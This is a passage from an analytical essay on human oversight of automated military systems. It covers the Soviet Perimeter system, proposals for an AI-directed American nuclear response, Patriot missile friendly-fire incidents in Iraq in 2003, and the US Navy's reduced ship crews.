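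That judgment may not hold for long in early warning. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. According to Agahi, the AI should find connections that human analysts might miss. Such fusion has the benefits and dangers of a single picture. Its value for nuclear warning will depend heavily on whether each command post keeps a feed that does not pass through the AI.

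The same question should decide any cut in the warning crew. In the invented example, removing the third officer who shares the AI display raises the chance of a missed false alarm only slightly, from 5.01 to 5.25 percent. Removing the officer with the separate feed raises it tenfold, from about 0.5 to 5.25 percent, though a manager who counted only people would treat the two cuts as equal.

The duty officer's authority needs to be decided separately from the size of the crew. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. Budura records a stricter version, under which SAC would not raise its alert until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. SAC could make this change without adding or removing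 officers.

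## Automatic retaliation: Perimeter and proposals to copy it

The officers who stopped the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 reported to leaders who were alive and could be reached. Soviet planners also had to prepare for an American strike that killed the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. They built Perimeter, a backup system for sending a launch order to the missiles after contact with Moscow was lost. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, but there is only weak evidence for their claim that it could launch a nuclear strike by itself. Perimeter still offers the best case for moving launch authority away from a country's leaders, because that case does not depend on a machine having better judgment than they do.

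### How the order would reach the missiles

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a "preliminary command", according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. After a warning of attack, a duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the command from portable terminals. This command did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still choose not to respond.

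The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders could no longer do so.

| Step | What reportedly happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders switch the system on in a crisis | Witnesses and researchers agree |
| Signs of nuclear strikes | Sensors register light, radiation, ground shock or air pressure | Accounts differ on which combination counts |
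| Loss of contact | Links to the leaders and the General Staff go dead | Researchers report it; some witnesses do not mention it |
| Bunker crew | A few officers decide whether to launch | Disputed |
| Command rockets | Rockets fly over the country and radio launch orders to the silos | Witnesses and researchers agree |

### Was it automatic?

The claim that no crew was needed comes largely from Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. In a December 1992 interview, he said there was "no need for anyone to push a button" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). He added that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

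Nine months later the missile designer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that his team had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had studied such systems but stopped work on them because they were too dangerous and unreliable (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

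These men were all speaking from memory, so a document from 1985 is more useful. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes a complaint by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Belyakov would hardly have complained if such a system already existed. The military could have installed an automatic trigger between 1985 and 1992, but Surikov's account makes that unlikely. Korobushin may have meant only that no leader would have to push a button.

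Podvig concludes that the automatic mode never operated and that somebody in the chain of command still had to assess the situation. It is unknown how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, calls the system "partially automatic". That seems fair, because the equipment helped to determine when the power to launch passed from the country's leaders to a few officers underground, though it did not decide whether to launch.

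Less is known about Perimeter's current state. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned launching on reliable data about incoming missiles, before any explosion. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders very little warning time.

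### Why a government might want it

An attacker may hope to escape retaliation by killing everyone who could order it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The victim would then retaliate only 10 percent of the time. If a backup system works in 80 percent of the cases where the leaders are lost, the chance of retaliation rises to

1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.82,

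or 82 percent, and the attack looks far less attractive.

A backup may also make leaders less likely to launch on a warning that could be false, if they believe that their forces will respond even after their deaths. This mattered especially to the Soviet Union, which had no radars near the United States and could not count on having enough time to confirm a warning. According to Podvig, the 1983 alarm would probably have led at most to a preliminary command, even if the leaders had believed it.

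Not all Soviet witnesses support this picture of patience. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as satellites and radars detected an attack, and that a decision took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites from Moscow. Surikov said the basic posture was to strike first if an attack seemed imminent, because informed leaders doubted that their forces could respond after being hit. Perimeter gave leaders a reason to wait, but whether they would have waited is uncertain.

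### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need its own automated system because warning times were shrinking. Submarine-launched missiles had already cut the usual 30 minutes to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in 6. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning.

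They considered three other responses: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and American missiles close enough to put rivals under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select the matching response from those the President had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They conceded that AI fails often and that a program can't learn nuclear war by repeated play, as it can the board game Go.

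*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the proposal in more detail. In peacetime, a newly elected President would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would show the President the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

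In manual mode, the AI advises the President. This might help a President who has never practised for such a decision, though an option chosen years earlier may not suit the actual crisis. Automatic mode removes the President's decision at the moment of attack. It would conflict with the American policy in section 1638, which calls for positive human actions to carry out the President's decisions. Supporters could still say it meets the narrow pledge of human control, because a human chose every response in advance.

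The proposal also lacks Perimeter's main safeguard. Perimeter reportedly required nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The proposed American system, in automatic mode, could respond to incoming weapons before any had exploded and while the President was still alive. This would be launch on warning with no person to question the warning, so the argument that a dead hand lets leaders wait does not support the proposal. O'Brien (2019) rejected the idea of an American dead hand in *Whither Skynet?*, within a month of the first article.

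More survivable forces and command posts would deal with much of the same problem. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths before responding and radically changing a modernisation plan that already cost $494 billion over ten years. But a faster counterstrike does not stop missiles already in flight, so automation saves those lives only if it deters the attack, which survivable forces can also do.

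### An experiment with automated threats

A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is close to suicidal, so the other side may expect a leader to back down. A computer can be programmed to carry out the threat anyway. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. Horowitz is the former official who presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

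They tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning system detected a NATO strike. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support British participation.

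In the first two studies, members of the public each saw one version. The second study used milder wording about the computer's control. In the third, Members of Parliament (MPs) saw both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No significant change; about 39% in both versions |
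| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The MPs became more willing to back down although they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down from an unprecedented computerised threat would be easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation has been tested. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later article for a wider audience, states without qualification that automated threats "were more credible", which overstates the results for the MPs.

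Respondents in the experiments also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which made the threat easy to believe. The experiments tested a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter's threat was to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which is much easier to believe without a machine. The results are therefore better evidence of why an aggressor might want automation than of whether it would prevent a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call such systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend them.

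### False triggers, secrecy and cancellation

Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, lists events that could set off Perimeter by mistake: a meteorite, a terrorist's nuclear bomb, an attack by a third country, or a cyberattack that cuts the links to Moscow. About once a year an asteroid explodes somewhere in the atmosphere with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT. Assume that Perimeter is on for ten days a year and that such an explosion matters only within 100 kilometres of Moscow, an area that covers about 0.0062 percent of the Earth. The yearly chance is then

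0.000062 × (10 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 600,000, even before counting the need to lose contact with the leaders. A meteorite also produces no burst of nuclear radiation.

A real nuclear explosion in Moscow is a much more serious problem because it would set off every kind of sensor and could also cut the links to the leadership, so a single event could meet both conditions. Having several kinds of sensor helps establish that a bomb has exploded, but none of them shows who sent it. Lowther and McGiffin's requirement that several algorithms agree has a similar weakness, since misleading data could lead them all to produce the same error.

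Defenders reply that leaders would activate the system only in a crisis, but that is when cyberattacks and overloaded communications are most likely. Defenders also say the system may be less dangerous than launching on warning, a view Barrett reports without fully endorsing. That comparison is reasonable for a system that waits for explosions before retaliating.

A system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Belyakov understood this, and the proposal he backed included "a notification to the adversary", but the Soviet Union never gave one. Barrett answers that the system may have been meant mainly to reassure Soviet generals, so that they would feel less need to strike first. That is plausible, but it means abandoning the claim that Perimeter deterred Washington while it was secret.

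Lowther and McGiffin would have the President tell the adversary when automatic mode was on. The adversary might not believe it, since a government could make the same announcement without building the system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that tests and public or private statements could make the claim more convincing, and that even a small chance of its being true might deter an adversary. If so, a bluff could provide some deterrence without the risk of a false launch.

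Cancellation is a harder problem. If leaders can easily switch the system off, an adversary may expect them to do so under pressure, but if they cannot, they have no way to stop a mistake. Perimeter partly avoids this dilemma because leaders keep control while they are still in contact, but they lose the ability to cancel when communications fail. In the American proposal, the President could return the system to manual mode. To stop a false launch, however, someone would have to discover the error and reach the President within the same few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short for a decision.

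### What the bunker crew adds

Barrett expects the person in the bunker to know little beyond what the system reports. In one of Barrett's hypothetical scenarios, terrorists explode nuclear bombs near Washington and Moscow two minutes apart. The Russian official feels the second blast, sees that the links are dead and that the console shows every condition as met, and has an hour to decide. Neither the official nor any additional officers at the same console would know about the Washington explosion, the one fact that would cast doubt on an American attack.

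Even so, the crew provides some protection. If the sensors register a nearby explosion that nobody felt, the officers have reason to suspect a fault. They can wait to see whether contact returns. They also guard against a hacked program, as people at other posts do. And they can refuse to launch, since by then deterrence has failed and retaliating would only kill more people.

The possibility of refusal weakens deterrence only slightly. If the crew in the earlier example refused one time in ten, the backup would work in 72 percent of cases instead of 80, and the chance of retaliation would fall from 82 percent to about 75. An attacker willing to accept a 75 percent chance of nuclear retaliation would probably also accept an 82 percent chance.

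Perimeter saved no staff and added a post whose holders would, in some circumstances, have the power of a head of state. The usual reasons for requiring two people are therefore especially strong there. To judge who had attacked, the crew would need information from outside the system, such as radar data on where the missiles came from or a radio link to another surviving command post.

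## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The officers in Perimeter's bunker would know little beyond what their console showed. The American soldiers who operated Patriot, an air-defence missile system, were often in a similar position during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each control station had a crew that could stop a launch, but Patriot missiles still destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

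### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, describes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) a tactical control officer in the right seat and an assistant in the left, who selects a track with a joystick to start identifying it. The battalion's command post coordinates several batteries, and an officer there, the tactical director, gives them orders.

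The battery's computer classifies each object mainly by how it flies. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An object that flies like a missile and does not answer appears on the screen as a missile. The soldiers can compare that symbol with whatever else they know. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that what happens next depends on the operating mode.

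| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the track | Computer | Computer |
| Launch | Only if an operator authorises it | Computer launches unless an operator stops it |
| After launch | Operator can abort the missile in flight | Operator can abort the missile in flight |
| Human role | In the loop | On the loop |

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, and crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army had great confidence in the mode. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, to no effect.

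### March 23: the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

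The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an ordinary descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew had poor information about nearby aircraft.

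If the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The battery's operating mode is somewhat uncertain. The British summary describes the crew deciding to fire and launching the missile, whereas Hawley implies that batteries were generally in automatic mode at the time. If a soldier did authorise the shot, the battery had a human in the loop in the strictest sense, but this did not prevent the error.

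### March 24: the F-16

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the battery was preparing to launch and that the pilot averted disaster by firing first.

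StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but it gives no source. If this is true, a system designed for human supervision was running with nobody in a position to stop a launch.

### April 2: the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

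US Central Command dates the next shootdown to April 2. A user-written entry in the Aviation Safety Network, *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, puts it at 12:45 a.m. on April 3 in Iraq, when it was still April 2 in Washington. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. A Patriot battery reported his aircraft as a missile, the battalion's command post agreed, and seconds later a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Riggs's unnamed Army sources said the second battery, Echo, saw a predicted impact point on its own position.

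According to Hawley, the tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired and killed White. Central Command's summary says instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley also doubts that the radars mistook White's aircraft for a missile. He believes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track, and that the Patriot missile, which has its own seeker, detected no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18. The battalion's data recorders were not working, according to Riggs, so investigators could not reconstruct the event exactly.

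The standby procedure put a human back in the loop, but if Hawley is right, that person unknowingly authorised the launch through an action meant to do something else. The Pentagon's later directive on autonomous weapons addresses this problem by requiring controls that make clear what the machine will do. The agreement among the three posts may also have been weak evidence, because the same interference could have affected several radars together, which is a common-cause failure.

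An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### Four thousand friendly flights for each enemy missile

Patriot performed its main task, stopping ballistic missiles, well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage. Holding fire can also be deadly. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, recounts how a timing error in Patriot's software let a Scud through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991, where it killed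 28 American soldiers.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties, but those two mistakes made up 18 percent of its eleven engagements. As with early warning, when real attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of alarms are false.

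The board blamed three weaknesses. The encrypted form of IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. The board therefore wanted operators to have more control. This was sensible when batteries faced nine missiles in a month, but would be less sensible if they faced dozens in a minute. Hawley accepts that a mass attack calls for a high degree of automation.

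### The same crews, different results

Riggs reports two further cases in which crews saw friendly aircraft as missiles and did not fire.

| Battery | On the screen | Time and other information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado's, March 23 | A missile aimed at the battery | About a minute; poor link to battalion | Fired |
| Echo, April 2 | A missile aimed at the battery | Seconds; other posts agreed | Fired |
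| Alpha, April 2 | The other F/A-18, shown as a missile | More time, about 100 miles to the rear | Held fire despite orders to launch |
| Echo, the next day | Fifteen missiles | No contact with battalion | Held fire |

Alpha's officers used their extra time to examine the target's flight data. A single tab on the display showed whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Echo fired before anyone there could check. The next day Echo had the authority to shoot without confirmation, but its officers no longer trusted the system.

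The evidence for the last two rows comes from unnamed sources, and four cases cannot prove much. Still, the batteries had the same kind of two-seat control station, so the number of operators does not explain why some fired and others held back. Time, independent information and a willingness to doubt the screen explain it much better. A third soldier might have helped Echo on April 2 by checking the target's speed while the other two prepared to fire. But that soldier would have needed training to look for false missiles, which the crews largely lacked, and adding soldiers who trusted the same symbol would have done almost nothing.

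### How operators lose their skill

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that they start to skip their checks after long periods without trouble. When something odd happens, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening. Over months and years they also lose the ability to do the task themselves, because the computer does it for them.

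The Army had assumed that a more automated system could be run by operators with less skill, and after 1991 it reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews. Hawley argues that automation often requires more expertise, because the computer handles the routine cases and leaves the operator with the unusual ones. To judge those, the operator has to understand both the air battle and how the computer reached its answer. Training before the 2003 war consisted largely of rote drills that qualified soldiers for duty. According to Riggs, crews could not practise on the false tracks that worried them because the manufacturer's trainer could not get the system to reproduce those tracks.

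Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. For decades, systems like Patriot have had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody has clearly defined. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet it.

This weakens one common argument for smaller crews. Software may reduce the daily work enough for one operator to replace two, but the remaining operator may need much longer training and more practice at difficult cases. Better software does not remove the problem, because operators get less practice at catching its mistakes as they become rarer. Simulators can supply some of that practice, though Hawley warns that they reproduce extreme situations poorly.

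### What changed after 2003

The quickest change left the soldiers at their consoles but reduced their authority to fire. After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

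The Army also accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, trained soldiers on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question a classification. But it did not make the training much longer, and its personnel system still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no counts, so the mistakes may have become rarer. If a test includes only enemy missiles, a crew can pass by firing at everything. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, said in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

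### When the machine was right

Less trust in the machine would have saved the Tornado. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded as climbing. More trust in Aegis's data might have saved the airliner.

Crews therefore need a way to find out whether the person or the machine is wrong. Telling them to trust their equipment more, or less, is not enough. An AI adviser that showed the aircraft was climbing might well have helped aboard the *Vincennes*. That is a good reason to give a crew such a program, but not to remove the officers who would have to act on its output.

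*Machine Failing* attributes both cases to confusing controls. It argues that crews end up with them because the Pentagon usually lets operators try new software only near the end of development, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

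### Friendly fire since 2024

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Navy's inquiry blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and poor cohesion among naval units. Those problems resemble the ones in Iraq in 2003.

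The 2026 war against Iran has so far provided less evidence about air-defence crews. Friendly fire apparently brought down at least four American fighters, but no ground battery is known to have been responsible. Three F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on March 2, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation. The War Zone, a military news site, later cited a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. On December 4 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The military had not released its full findings on the F-16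 by December 7.

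## US Navy ships designed for smaller crews

The Army had relied on automation to make up for less training in its Patriot crews, and in 2001 the US Navy began relying on technology and new working methods to make up for having fewer sailors. It reduced the crews of existing warships and designed new ones to sail with far fewer people. Little of the technology expected to replace their labour was AI, and captains kept all their powers. The ships are therefore a fairly clean test of reducing crew size without changing who has the authority to make decisions.

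### How the Navy calculated a crew

The Navy called its policy "optimal manning". In October 2001 it began trials on a cruiser and a destroyer to find out which jobs at sea it could merge or drop. It combined several watch posts and stopped keeping lookouts on the port and starboard sides in normal conditions. In March 2004 it applied the results to the rest of its cruisers and destroyers.

The Navy calculates how many enlisted sailors a ship needs by dividing the ship's weekly hours of work by the hours it assumes one sailor can work. A smaller crew can therefore come from less work or a longer assumed week. The Navy used both, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010). In February 2002 it raised the standard week from 67 hours to 70. It also cut an allowance for delays and interruptions from 20 percent of the work to between 2 and 8 percent, and halved the allowance for getting tools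 out and putting them away.

These changes look minor, but an invented example shows their effect. Suppose that a ship has 10,000 hours of work a week and that the allowance for delays applies to all of it. Under the old standards the ship needs

10,000 × 1.20 ÷ 67 ≈ 179 sailors,

and under the new ones, with a 5 percent allowance, it needs

10,000 × 1.05 ÷ 70 = 150 sailors.

The crew falls by 16 percent although nobody has found a way to do any of the work faster.

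Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to bring calculated crew sizes down to the number of posts the Navy was already funding. They thought the formula was too generous because ships had long managed with fewer sailors than it required, but the ships may have been understaffed all along. The officials cited a 2001 study to support a longer workweek, but the study covered only one ship and warned against applying its findings to others.

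Between 2001 and 2009, the average number of enlisted sailors required fell from 383 to 301 on a cruiser and from 324 to 259 on a destroyer. The number assigned fell by less, from 342 to 291 on a cruiser and from 290 to 240 on a destroyer, because the Navy had never filled every post.

### Two new designs

The Navy hoped for much larger savings from ships designed for small crews from the start. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) and *Military Personnel* (2003) give the figures for the two new classes.

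| Ship | Earlier crew | Later crew |
|---|---|---|
| Arleigh Burke destroyer (enlisted sailors required) | 324 in 2001 | 259 in 2009 |
| Littoral Combat Ship (core crew) | 40 planned | 50 from 2013 |
| Zumwalt destroyer (target for the crew) | 95 in 1998 | 125 to 175 by 2003 |

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small warship for shallow coastal waters, with interchangeable equipment for use against boats, mines or submarines. The planned total was 78 people, made up of a core crew, about 15 specialists and an aviation team of 23, according to GAO's 2010 audit *Littoral Combat Ship*. An older frigate needed about 170. The new ship would have no administrative staff aboard, and contractors would do most of the preventive maintenance.

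The first ship, USS *Freedom*, left for a ten-month deployment to Singapore in 2013. The Navy had added ten sailors to the core crew at the last minute, and Breaking Defense reported that they arrived so unprepared that they needed as much training during the voyage as the other forty combined. GAO found that even with the extra sailors, the crew slept about six hours a day, below the Navy standard of eight, and relied on the weapons specialists and contractors aboard to help with its own duties. Specialists in mines or submarines have different skills, so they might not be able to help in the same way. The rigid schedule for contractor maintenance also limited how far the ship could sail.

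Some of the labour had moved ashore. The Navy's estimate of the shore staff needed to support these ships rose from 271 in 2011 to 862 by 2014. That added about eleven posts ashore for each of the 52 ships then planned, on top of the ten extra at sea. The Navy also planned for three crews to take turns on two ships, so a ship that sailed with 50 core sailors would need 75 on the payroll. GAO estimated that each ship's yearly cost was approaching or might exceed that of larger ships with bigger crews. The Pentagon objected that the costs of such different ships were not comparable, and the estimates were uncertain. Some of *Freedom*'s troubles were also typical of a first deployment.

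The Zumwalt was a more radical design, for which the Navy first set a goal of 95 crew, compared with 365 on the older Arleigh Burke destroyer by GAO's count. Plans cut the number of watch posts from 61 to 20, and weekly work on administration, meals, supply and similar support from 5,500 hours to 833. At 67 hours per sailor per week, the cut in support work alone equals the work of about 70 people. Some of the proposed methods would remove work, such as designing rooms without corners, which are quicker to clean. Others would only move it off the ship, such as sending personnel paperwork to offices on land.

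GAO calculated that a crew of 150 instead of 365 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, and more than $18 billion for a class of 32. But the plan depended on immature technology, including automatic systems for controlling fires and other damage, and the Navy relaxed its target to between 125 and 175, still less than half the crew of the older ship. The Navy ordered only three Zumwalts, so it could not achieve most of the savings projected for the class.

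### What the Navy saved and what it spent

The Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed the readiness of its ships, and began to restore some of the posts. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) then compared the policy's savings with the cost of maintenance. The table shows changes in the average yearly cost per ship from the start of optimal manning to 2015, in millions of 2015 dollars. The figures are from testimony to the Senate that September by John Pendleton, the GAO director responsible for the work (Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*). The last column shows how much of the rise in maintenance costs would have to be due to the crew cuts to cancel out the saving.

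| Ship class | Personnel | Maintenance | Share that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | 6% |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | 6% |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | 73% |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | No saving |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | 36% |

The evidence does not quite support Pendleton's description of this as an illustration of the "no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch adage" in GAO's 2017 interview *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews*. Navy officials blamed smaller crews for part of the rise in maintenance costs, but they also blamed longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate these causes.

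It seems likely that the crew cuts on destroyers and cruisers lost money, since they would have done so by causing only about a sixteenth of the cost increase. The savings on these ships were small partly because the Navy had restored some of their sailors by 2015. The evidence that the cuts lost money is much weaker for amphibious assault ships, where they would have to have caused nearly three-quarters of the increase.

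The first audit also found no clear evidence of more accidents. Sailors told GAO in 2010 that smaller crews were damaging their ships and could lead to more mishaps, but serious mishaps on cruisers and destroyers showed no definite trend from 2001 to 2009. Inspectors judged one of 59 such ships unfit for sustained combat from 2003 to 2007, and six of 26 in the next two years. GAO considered these numbers too small to establish a trend. The inspection results may also have made the ships look better than they were, because crews that used to prepare for inspections alone now borrowed people from other ships and from bases.

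### The work that the calculation missed

The Navy counted only work at sea because it assumed that a ship in port has less to do. Sailors said that work in port was growing. Ships had to post more guards against terrorist attack and train sailors for that duty, while repair centers ashore had shrunk and left more work to the crews. Fewer sailors were also aboard to share the work, since many took courses or leave while in port.

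Training was another hidden task. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs that they worked through aboard ship, which saved about $50 million a year. Officers and senior sailors on the eleven ships GAO visited said that people taught by computer needed more instruction after they arrived, when there were fewer colleagues to give it. Senior sailors ended up doing some of the junior sailors' work. In one test, however, engineering students on a new course that combined computers with instructors remembered more than those on the old one.

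A crew also needs spare people to cover for those who are ill, on loan to another ship or not yet qualified. In a hypothetical example, a repair takes two trained sailors, and each sailor is unavailable 10 percent of the time. A ship with three such sailors can do the repair 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a ship with two. An auditor who watched the repair would see two people working and might conclude that the third was unnecessary.

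A sailor whose ordinary job, such as updating supply records, has been automated may still be needed in an emergency to fight a fire or shut off a flooded compartment. Smaller crews also made routine operations harder. Destroyer crews told GAO that they had been able to run two stations at the same time when taking on supplies at sea, but with fewer sailors they could run only one. They therefore spent longer sailing close beside another ship, which is dangerous.

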